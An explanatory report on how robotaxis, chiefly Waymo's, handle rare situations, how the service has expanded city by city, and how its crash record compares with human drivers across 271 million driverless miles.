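# Rare situations in driverless driving and what they show about the limits of trustworthy AI autonomy

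## Driverless cars, rare situations and the question they raise

A robotaxi is a taxi that passengers order through a phone app and that a computer system in the car drives without a human driver. The largest service in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It has carried the public without a human driver since 2020. On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do. They still mishandle situations that are rare or look different from what their engineers prepared for. People who study the technology disagree about how much those failures should limit trust in it.

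A ride in May 2026 is an example of this kind of failure. Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident, was about five minutes into a trip back to the city on Highway 101 when his Waymo came to a construction zone. According to *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026), the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones into the construction zone and sped up. Slade remembered signs and lights as well as cones. A highway patrol car chased the Waymo, with shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

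On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and recalled robotaxis seldom go back to a workshop. Waymo owned all 3,871 affected vehicles and sent them new software in the second half of June.

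### How a driverless car works

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Waymo's uses cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and compares their readings with a detailed map prepared in advance. The software uses these data to identify the lanes, signals, vehicles, people and cones around the car. It then predicts where each moving object may go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. A planner chooses the car's path and speed by weighing the risk of collision against traffic law, comfort and progress, and the controls turn that plan into steering and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second. Neural networks trained on recorded and simulated driving now do much of this work, and newer designs separate the stages less clearly,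 but the division still helps in reading an accident report. The system makes a perception error if it fails to recognise a construction zone, and a planning error if it detects every cone correctly but ranks the hazards wrongly.

Many cars on sale can steer and brake themselves but are not driverless. The usual way to tell them from driverless cars is the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. At Level 2, the car controls steering and speed while a human watches the road and steps in when needed. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. Level 4 cars, which include robotaxis such as Waymo's, need no human driver, even when something breaks, but only within stated conditions. Level 5 cars have no such conditions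 and can drive themselves wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. The difference between Levels 2 and 4 matters for safety because a Level 2 car depends on an attentive person. Koopman warns in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference, and that drivers who overrate their car may stop watching the road.

The manufacturer assigns a level based on what the system is designed to do, not how well it does it. A Level 4 car that drives into roadworks is therefore still Level 4. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify a system's level. A higher level does not always mean a harder task. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather needs far more capable technology.

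### Where it may drive, and what happens when it cannot go on

The operational design domain of a Level 4 system is the stated set of conditions, including places, road types and weather, in which its designers meant it to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. For a robotaxi, the most visible part of the domain is the geofence, the mapped boundary outside which the car will not operate. A map on file at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shows Waymo's permitted area in Northern California, with lighter shading for the territory that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added on 21 November 2025. Until then, the company could operate in that part of the state only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted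 areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

The domain can also shrink. In April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy for its cars' handling of flooded roads, according to a notice from NHTSA.

Software can easily keep a car within a geofence because it tracks the car's position. Other limits are harder to detect, such as when rain gets heavier, dirt covers lane markings, or a crew puts out cones. In SAE International's scheme, the automated driving system itself must determine when such a change requires it to stop driving normally. This depends heavily on recognition, because a system that has misread its surroundings may also fail to detect that it has left the conditions it was built for.

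When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which means a stable, stopped state. The car may stop on the shoulder, but SAE International also allows it to stop in its current path, which can be a live traffic lane. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) gives the example of a car that hits a deer and loses sensors, so it can no longer tell whether its way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best this system can do, but a better system would have reached the shoulder, since the car still runs and the shoulder is free. The essay proposes the term "attainable" for the condition the damaged system can manage and "expected" for the one the vehicle and the road would permit. It argues that without a minimum standard of this kind, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular, because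 any system that always manages to stop somewhere would qualify.

A human may still help a driverless car. In remote assistance, a distant person responds to a request from the car or suggests an action while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the distant person steers and moves the car directly. SAE International treats remote assistance as compatible with driverless operation but does not count remote driving as automation. In its example of remote assistance, a Level 4 car meets unannounced roadworks and signals that it cannot proceed. A human then supplies a new path, and the car follows it. This process starts only when the car detects that it is stuck, so a car that mistakes the closed lane for an open one sends no request.

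Companies measure their experience in rider-only miles, which are miles driven with no human driver or safety operator in the car. Waymo's crash record now covers 271 million of them. The cars may have received remote assistance during any of those miles.

### Rare, unusual and unknown

Most driving consists of a fairly small number of common situations, such as following another car or waiting at a light. The long tail is the very large number of other situations that are each rare but together come up often. If a thousand different rare situations each occur once in ten million miles, a car will meet one of them every ten thousand miles on average. An edge case is a single situation from the long tail that a system may handle badly.

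A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data engineers used to train and test the system, however often it occurs on the road. Snow is common in Minneapolis, but it would be out-of-distribution for a system trained and tested only on data from Phoenix. People often use "edge case" for any surprising failure, which groups together problems that need different solutions.

Some situations are missing from the training data. For most systems, a light aircraft landing on a freeway is probably one of them. Engineers cannot supply examples of situations they have not thought of, so the car has to rely on general competence, or at least detect that something is wrong and stop in a sensible place.

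A situation that is rare but known poses a more ordinary problem, because a company can collect or simulate more examples of it or write a stricter rule. Engineers know that roads flood, for example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down, but might not stop. The fault was in how the cars responded to water they had detected.

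A familiar situation can also take an unusual form. Police officers direct traffic by hand every day, and Waymo's cars can follow their signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. More examples of ordinary hand signals would not obviously help, because the system has to apply what it has learned to an arrangement it has not seen. Closed lanes raise the same difficulty because, as Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* points out, lanes, cones and signs can change quickly.

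The boundaries between these cases are not sharp, and outsiders can seldom check them because companies keep most of their training data private. Some failures have little to do with rarity. School buses are common on American roads, yet in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then moved on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

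### The forecasts, and three views of what went wrong with them

Ten years ago, many industry leaders expected to have solved these problems by now. Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), said in a March 2015 TED talk that his team was committed to making sure his eldest son would not need a licence when he reached driving age in four and a half years. In August 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced that a car without a steering wheel or pedals would be in volume production for ride services by 2021. A month later, Lyft co-founder John Zimmer wrote that driverless cars would provide most of the ride-hailing company's rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

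None of this happened on time. By late November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles working in 15 metropolitan areas. The vehicle count is the one Rivers (2026) gives for Waymo's latest recalls in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had also pulled its vehicles off freeways in every market where they had been using them, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

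There are at least three ways to interpret this history. On the ceiling view, failures in unfamiliar situations will keep unsupervised autonomy below an acceptable standard however much data and time companies add. Strange situations will keep arising, and a system that learns from examples can't dependably handle those that resemble none of its examples. On the delay view, the forecasters were right about the direction of progress but wrong about the dates. Failures will shrink with experience and better models, partly because a lesson from one car's mistake can reach the whole fleet overnight, until autonomy is acceptable almost everywhere. The exceptions include conditions that people can't drive safely in either. Under SAE International's definition, even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. On the bounded view, autonomy becomes trustworthy only within restricted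 conditions and with human backup, so the geofence and the remote helper are lasting parts of a safe system.

The three views lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can observe.

| | Ceiling view | Delay view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Fall at first, then level off above an acceptable standard | Keep falling, in new places as well as old ones | Become acceptable inside the boundary, and rise again when operators widen it too far |
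| Fixes | Cure the reported case, while altered versions keep turning up | Hold, and carry over to related situations | Hold best where operators also narrow the conditions or add human help |
| Restrictions | Stay, or return after operators lift them | Disappear one after another, along with most human backup | Stay for good, although the boundary may move |

In these tests, the number of incidents can rise even while the failure rate falls. If a fleet doubles its mileage and its failure rate falls by a third, it will still have a third more failures. SAE International notes that a company may limit its operational design domain for business reasons, such as revenue or its appetite for risk, so an unchanged geofence does not prove that the car could not cope outside it. The delay view and the bounded view also fit the same map while operators are still expanding. They can be distinguished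 when a boundary moves, by whether failures jump and whether the company has to pull back.

The standard for acceptable driving also matters. One possible standard is to crash less often than human drivers. Another is to avoid dangerous mistakes that an ordinary competent driver would not make. A car can meet the first standard but fail the second. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", while Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal.

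## Waymo's expansion, one mapped area at a time

Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. The service was still small in 2023, when it gave a little over 10,000 public trips a week in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco. San Francisco had a waiting list until June 2024 and Los Angeles had one until November 2024, according to techyes. By November 2025 Waymo had added Austin and Atlanta, which CBS News counted as its fourth and fifth cities.

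Waymo then added ten more cities in a year. WNAX reported in February 2026 that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando had brought the total to ten markets. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened on 1 September, bringing the total to 14 cities. Las Vegas was the fifteenth. Waymo lists 15 more US cities as next, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), and is preparing to open in London and Tokyo. It hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

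Safety recalls give the most exact fleet counts, because a recall of driving software covers every car that runs it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles with software older than the release of 7 November 2024. Ride figures are less complete. The count for April 2025 is in aggregoctt's *Waymo’s robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*. For September 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a fleet estimate from Bloomberg. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives a ride count from state data for the same month, but only for California.

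| Date | Cities | Vehicles | Rides a week | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 3 | 1,212 | – | Waymo |
| Spring 2025 | 4 | 1,500 | over 250,000 | techyes; aggregoctt |
| February 2026 | 10 | about 3,000 | over 400,000 | WNAX |
| June 2026 | 11 | 3,871 | – | NHTSA |
| September 2026 | 14 | at least 3,800 | about 357,000 in California alone | Herger; Hubbard |
| November 2026 | 15 | 4,488 | – | Rivers |

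Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, or about 2.5 million a week. California had more than 2,100 of the fleet's roughly 3,800 cars. If the cars in other states were equally busy, a rough estimate is that the whole fleet gave 630,000 rides and drove 4.5 million miles a week in September. Cars in newly opened cities may well be less busy. In autumn 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had promised a million trips a week by the end of 2026. At California's September rate of rides per car, the 4,488 cars Waymo had in late November would give only about 750,000.

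Waymo's operating area is still small. The areas in Herger's city list total about 1,600 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island, and the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix make up more than 40 per cent of that. Most of the newer cities had 50 or 60 square miles each. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, where it already ran without drivers (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

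### How a new area opens

Waymo begins by driving the streets with its own staff in the cars. In Denver, its cars started testing and collecting three-dimensional data on the streets in September 2025, according to *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026). The company also studies local traffic law and driving habits and updates its software to suit them.

During supervised testing, the system drives while a trained specialist sits behind the wheel, ready to take over at any time. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), an application to the CPUC, acknowledges that specialists are more likely to take over in atypical traffic. Taking over is sensible, but it makes supervised miles least informative about the unusual situations that matter most here. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done next, but the simulation depends on how well they have modelled the other people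 in the scene.

In the next stage, the cars drive without the specialist. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Waymo was starting to run cars with no driver in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, carrying only its own employees. By late August, dozens of Waymo's new electric vehicles, called the Ojai, had carried employees around Denver for more than a month, and many trips had nobody aboard. Public service started on 1 September, a year after testing began. Waymo admitted riders gradually from a waiting list, and it opened San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app on 14 October. Each step exposes more people to any problems that did not show up in the previous one.

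A company also needs legal permission, which in California comes from two agencies. The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. The manufacturer must state its operational design domain, and the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk there. The CPUC then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. It reviews a passenger safety plan, including how riders find the right car, how they reach a human during the trip and what happens if someone outside threatens them.

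Waymo's latest expansion in California went through both the DMV and the CPUC. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area, including San Diego, Sacramento, Ojai and the whole Bay Area. Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January 2026. In May, CPUC staff asked for more detail on how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during large disruptions. The staff approved the plan on 14 August, and San Diego opened to the public 18 days later.

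The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave its approval over an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which warned that stalled Waymos could block streets and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff treated the cars' ability to operate safely on public roads as a matter for the DMV. They also rejected the transit agency's request for a local say because the commission had already settled that question in an earlier decision.

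The DMV's approval covers every type of road, from freeways to rural roads and car parks, at every speed limit and hour of the day, and in all rain and fog. Besides the boundary of the approved area, the main restriction is that the cars may not operate without a driver when there is widespread accumulation of snow or ice on the roadway.

In practice Waymo offers much less service than these limits allow, and it may narrow the area or conditions for some or all of its cars at any time. After the August approval, its state filings covered 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. Hubbard reads the filings as a statement of intent, because the state withholds the number of trips in each tract. The DMV can also withdraw permission, as it later did for freeways.

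### What the boundary keeps out

For each kind of rare situation, a driverless car's failure rate is the number of encounters per mile multiplied by the chance that the car mishandles an encounter. The total failure rate is the sum of these products over all the situations in the long tail. An operator can reduce the chance of a mistake through training and software fixes. It can also use a geofence to reduce the number of encounters, in some cases to nearly zero.

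Suppose a driverless system mishandles one in every hundred encounters with a snow-covered lane. In Phoenix it might meet such a lane once every million miles, so it would fail once every 100 million miles. In Minneapolis in January it might meet one every hundred miles, so it would fail once every 10,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same software could fail 10,000 times as often in one city as in another. Whether a driverless car "works" therefore depends on where and in what conditions it drives. A good record in Phoenix is evidence of how the car would perform in Minneapolis only in situations that the two cities share.

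Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) puts the company's experience in snow at only tens of thousands of miles, when it had more than 100 million driverless miles in all. It collected the snow miles in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The company trains its software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and the car slows down when it detects less grip. Engineers then test the system on real roads, in simulation, and on closed courses where they can make a car lose traction on ice. Even with this testing, Waymo plans to set rules for each place about when its cars will drive.

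A boundary works best against hazards that stay in one place or can be forecast. An operator can permanently leave a steep road off the map, and it can take its cars off the road before a storm. Waymo paused its entire Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026 because of forecasts of heavy rain and very high tides. City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, according to KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*. The temporary limits for flooded roads that spring had worked the same way, and every affected car had them by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

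A geofence helps much less with things a car can encounter on any street, such as road crews, fire engines, power cuts and people behaving strangely. Operators can keep cars away from a road closure once they know about it, but they may learn of it only when the first car arrives.

### What set the pace

Waymo's slow spread could mean that rare situations keep defeating its software. Several other causes would produce much the same map.

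Permits certainly take time. California took eight months, from December 2022 to August 2023, to process Waymo's first application to charge for driverless rides. It took six weeks to process the next expansion, under eight weeks for the one after that, and six and a half months for the latest. In August 2025, Waymo (2025) named Miami, Dallas and Washington, D.C., as its next cities. Miami and Dallas have opened, but Washington had no rules that allowed a car without a human behind the wheel when Waymo announced its plans there.

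Denver and Tampa opened on the same day as San Diego, although they did not have to go through California's two agencies. All three cities had also started employee rides in the same month. This suggests that Waymo's own preparation set the date in Denver and Tampa, and that California's process may have delayed San Diego by only a few weeks. Sacramento received its approval along with San Diego, but Waymo did not announce new service there in October.

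Vehicle supply probably mattered more in earlier years than it does now. In mid-2025 Waymo had 1,500 cars and planned to reach 3,500 in 2026, a number it had passed by June. Cars now look plentiful in California, where rides fell by 3 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026 while miles rose by 18 per cent. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41 to 48 per cent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, although some of those cars may have been preparing new territory. New models still cause delays, because Waymo has to test them with a specialist aboard before they can carry passengers. According to Waymo, the Hyundai Ioniq 5 was at that stage in July.

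Waymo's costs are harder to judge from outside because Alphabet reports its results together with those of several other businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, that group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million. If Waymo accounts for much of the loss, it has a reason to add cities carefully, however well its cars drive. But Waymo has not been short of money. Hong reports that it raised $16 billion in February, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

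Liability and public trust can't be fully separated from how the cars drive. A robotaxi company has no driver to share the blame with, and one bad crash can harm its business far more than the damages it pays. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, lost its California permits three weeks after a single crash in October 2023. Waymo therefore has good reason to move slowly even if its cars are already safer than human drivers. But this is caution about rare failures, and it would fade if the company were confident that it had found them all. Rare situations were also a concern in the review of Waymo's latest permit. California's staff wanted more detail on two subjects, one of which was large disruptions like the one the San Francisco power cut had caused a month before Waymo applied.

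Opposition has had less effect than one might expect. The CPUC received two protests against the latest expansion, from San Diego's transit system and its taxicab committee, and 29 letters of support, many from disability groups and business associations. Tens of thousands of people had signed up for rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service opened.

China offers a partial check, because costs and regulators differ there. Baidu, the search company, said its Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, a level Waymo had passed that April. Baidu says its purpose-built robotaxi costs under $30,000, and several Chinese cities have courted the industry. Apollo Go still opens city by city, inside approved zones, much as Waymo does. Cheaper cars and willing local governments evidently haven't been enough to remove those boundaries.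 The comparison doesn't show why, because Chinese authorities draw many of the zones themselves.

The number of cities is therefore weak evidence for the ceiling view. Waymo took five years to reach its first five cities and one year to add the next ten, which is hard to explain if each new city brought a new set of situations that the software could not handle. In its application to the CPUC, Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable to new environments, and the past year mostly supports that. The company still validates each area before it removes the driver, so it does not assume that the technology will transfer.

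Better evidence comes from restrictions that persist where Waymo already has a permit, cars and customers. Snow is the clearest case, because a company that wants to serve Denver and Detroit has a strong commercial reason to drive in it. Waymo began driverless testing in downtown Detroit in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes the region's snow and ice as potentially one of the industry's toughest tests. If the cars keep running through the winter with few failures, the delay view gains support. If Waymo is still parking them whenever snow settles several winters from now, the bounded view will look stronger.

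## Waymo's crash record over 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in the five areas where the company compares them with human drivers: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Almost two-thirds of those miles were in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Waymo publishes the comparison on a safety page that it updates every few months. The page compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

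| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version of this comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and showed 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. In March, Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 92 per cent over 170 million miles, and in June, Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent over 220 million.

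The reduction in injuries of any kind was 82 per cent in every 2026 update. Each update includes all the earlier miles, so the cars' record relative to human drivers over the latest 100 million miles must have been similar to their record before. This could be the start of the levelling-off that the ceiling view predicts, but the cars' injury rate is already less than a fifth of the human rate, and other drivers seem to cause many of the remaining injuries.

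### The crashes that remain

Waymo also divides the injury crashes by type. The main types are below.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
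| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, and they make up nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have. Airbag deployments follow a similar pattern. Waymo's cars had 12 at intersections, compared with the 241 that human drivers would have had, but 34 in front-to-rear crashes, compared with 57 for human drivers.

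*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) separates two kinds of rear-end crash that Waymo's table combines: hitting the vehicle ahead and being hit from behind. From 2021 to 2024, driverless Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often, and that difference could be due to chance because it is based on 13 crashes.

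More recent crashes look much the same. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

Software in the front car can avoid braking unexpectedly, though it can't make the driver behind pay attention. One of the 78 crashes happened after a Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and another after a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a dog.

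The most dramatic crash in the review also began when a Waymo stopped. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it. Just over two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

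That crash does not count in Waymo's comparison because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records leave out untouched vehicles too, so the rule treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it excludes some of the harm that a badly placed stop can cause. The comparison also leaves out failures that cause no crash, such as blocking a street.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from the reports that operators of driverless cars have had to file with NHTSA since 2021. These reports include much more minor collisions than people usually report to the police. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

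The human figures come from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where Waymo operates. For both human drivers and its own cars, Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

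Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for unreported injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human rate by about 1.47 (1 divided by 0.68). Without this correction, the benchmark for any injury would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

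Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If a robotaxi company drives 80 per cent of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2 crashes per million miles. Waymo divides each area into small map cells and does the same calculation across them.

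These choices affect the results a good deal. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. That is why Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco but only 65 per cent in Los Angeles.

The benchmark leaves out freeways, from which California has since barred Waymo's cars, so it can't show whether they were safer than human drivers there. It includes little or no driving in snow. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. That may put Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison, since human drivers crash more often late at night. Waymo also combines data from all its software versions, so a recent fault would barely change the total.

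### Checks from outside the company

Waymo chose the method, supplied the mileage and did the analysis, so it is open to the objection that it is assessing its own safety. Waymo responds that the crash reports are public, the method has passed peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic, but they still depend on the company for the mileage.

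Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. To account for unreported crashes, they read the accounts of the driverless ones and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people had failed to report. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent of 736 incidents across all companies. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower for all crashes and 81 per cent lower for those with injuries.

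IIHS found a much smaller reduction in San Francisco, 35 per cent for all crashes. Its benchmark covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the denser city. The human injury rate across that area was only 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of the figure Waymo uses. The correction for unreported injuries explains part of the gap, and the choice of streets probably explains most of the rest. Even compared with this low human rate, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was about three-quarters lower.

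Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. They deployed 0.05 times per million miles, against 1.06 for human-driven vehicles, so empty cars can't explain most of the safety gain.

Insurance claims give a better idea of who was to blame, because an insurer pays a liability claim only when its customer may owe something. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. These figures fit the front-to-rear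 pattern, since the driver behind usually pays. But Waymo's involvement makes the study less independent than the IIHS study.

Critics quoted by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that severe crashes are few, and they want more independent evaluation. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, is more persuaded. In a comment Waymo published in June, she said the consistent results across cities supported the conclusions. David Harkey, IIHS's president, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he also warned that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo's rivals do not have to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

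### What three serious crashes can prove

The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is based on a very small number of Waymo crashes, about three. A reduction of 55 crashes, or 94.8 per cent, implies that human drivers would have had about 58 (55 divided by 0.948). The city figures imply that two of Waymo's crashes were in the Bay Area and one was in Phoenix.

A count of 3 could easily have been higher or lower by chance. If serious crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The exact 95 per cent interval for the average count then runs from 0.62 to 8.77. An average of 0.62 crashes would produce 3 or more only 2.5 per cent of the time, and an average of 8.77 would produce 3 or fewer just as rarely.

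Dividing both ends of the range by 58 gives a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. Luck therefore can't plausibly explain the gap between Waymo and the average driver, although errors in the benchmark could still change its size. The count is too small to show whether the cars improved as the published reduction rose from 92 to 95 per cent. The count may also rise later, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

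Two of the three are probably fatal crashes, since the category includes deaths and the places match. In both, other people's driving seems to have mattered more than Waymo's.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated the distance needed, starting from the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

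Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If r is the death rate per mile, the chance that the fleet drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, it must drive until that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the calculation requires a record with no deaths. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page by a Texas injury lawyer, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026.

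- **San Francisco, 19 January 2025.** A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that this was the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that the Waymo was not being blamed.
- **Tempe, Arizona, 14 September 2025.** A motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian. Another car then struck and killed the rider, and its driver fled. This sequence comes from a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Boing Boing (2025).
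- **Dallas, 7 August 2026.** An SUV hit a man who had walked into the road and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, the Waymo had detected him about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 mph to 5 mph before he struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault.

These accounts give no sign that a Waymo initiated a fatal crash, although the company supplied the details from Tempe and some of those from Dallas. Leaving out the crashes because a Waymo apparently didn't initiate them would bias the comparison, since the human rate also includes drivers who did nothing wrong.

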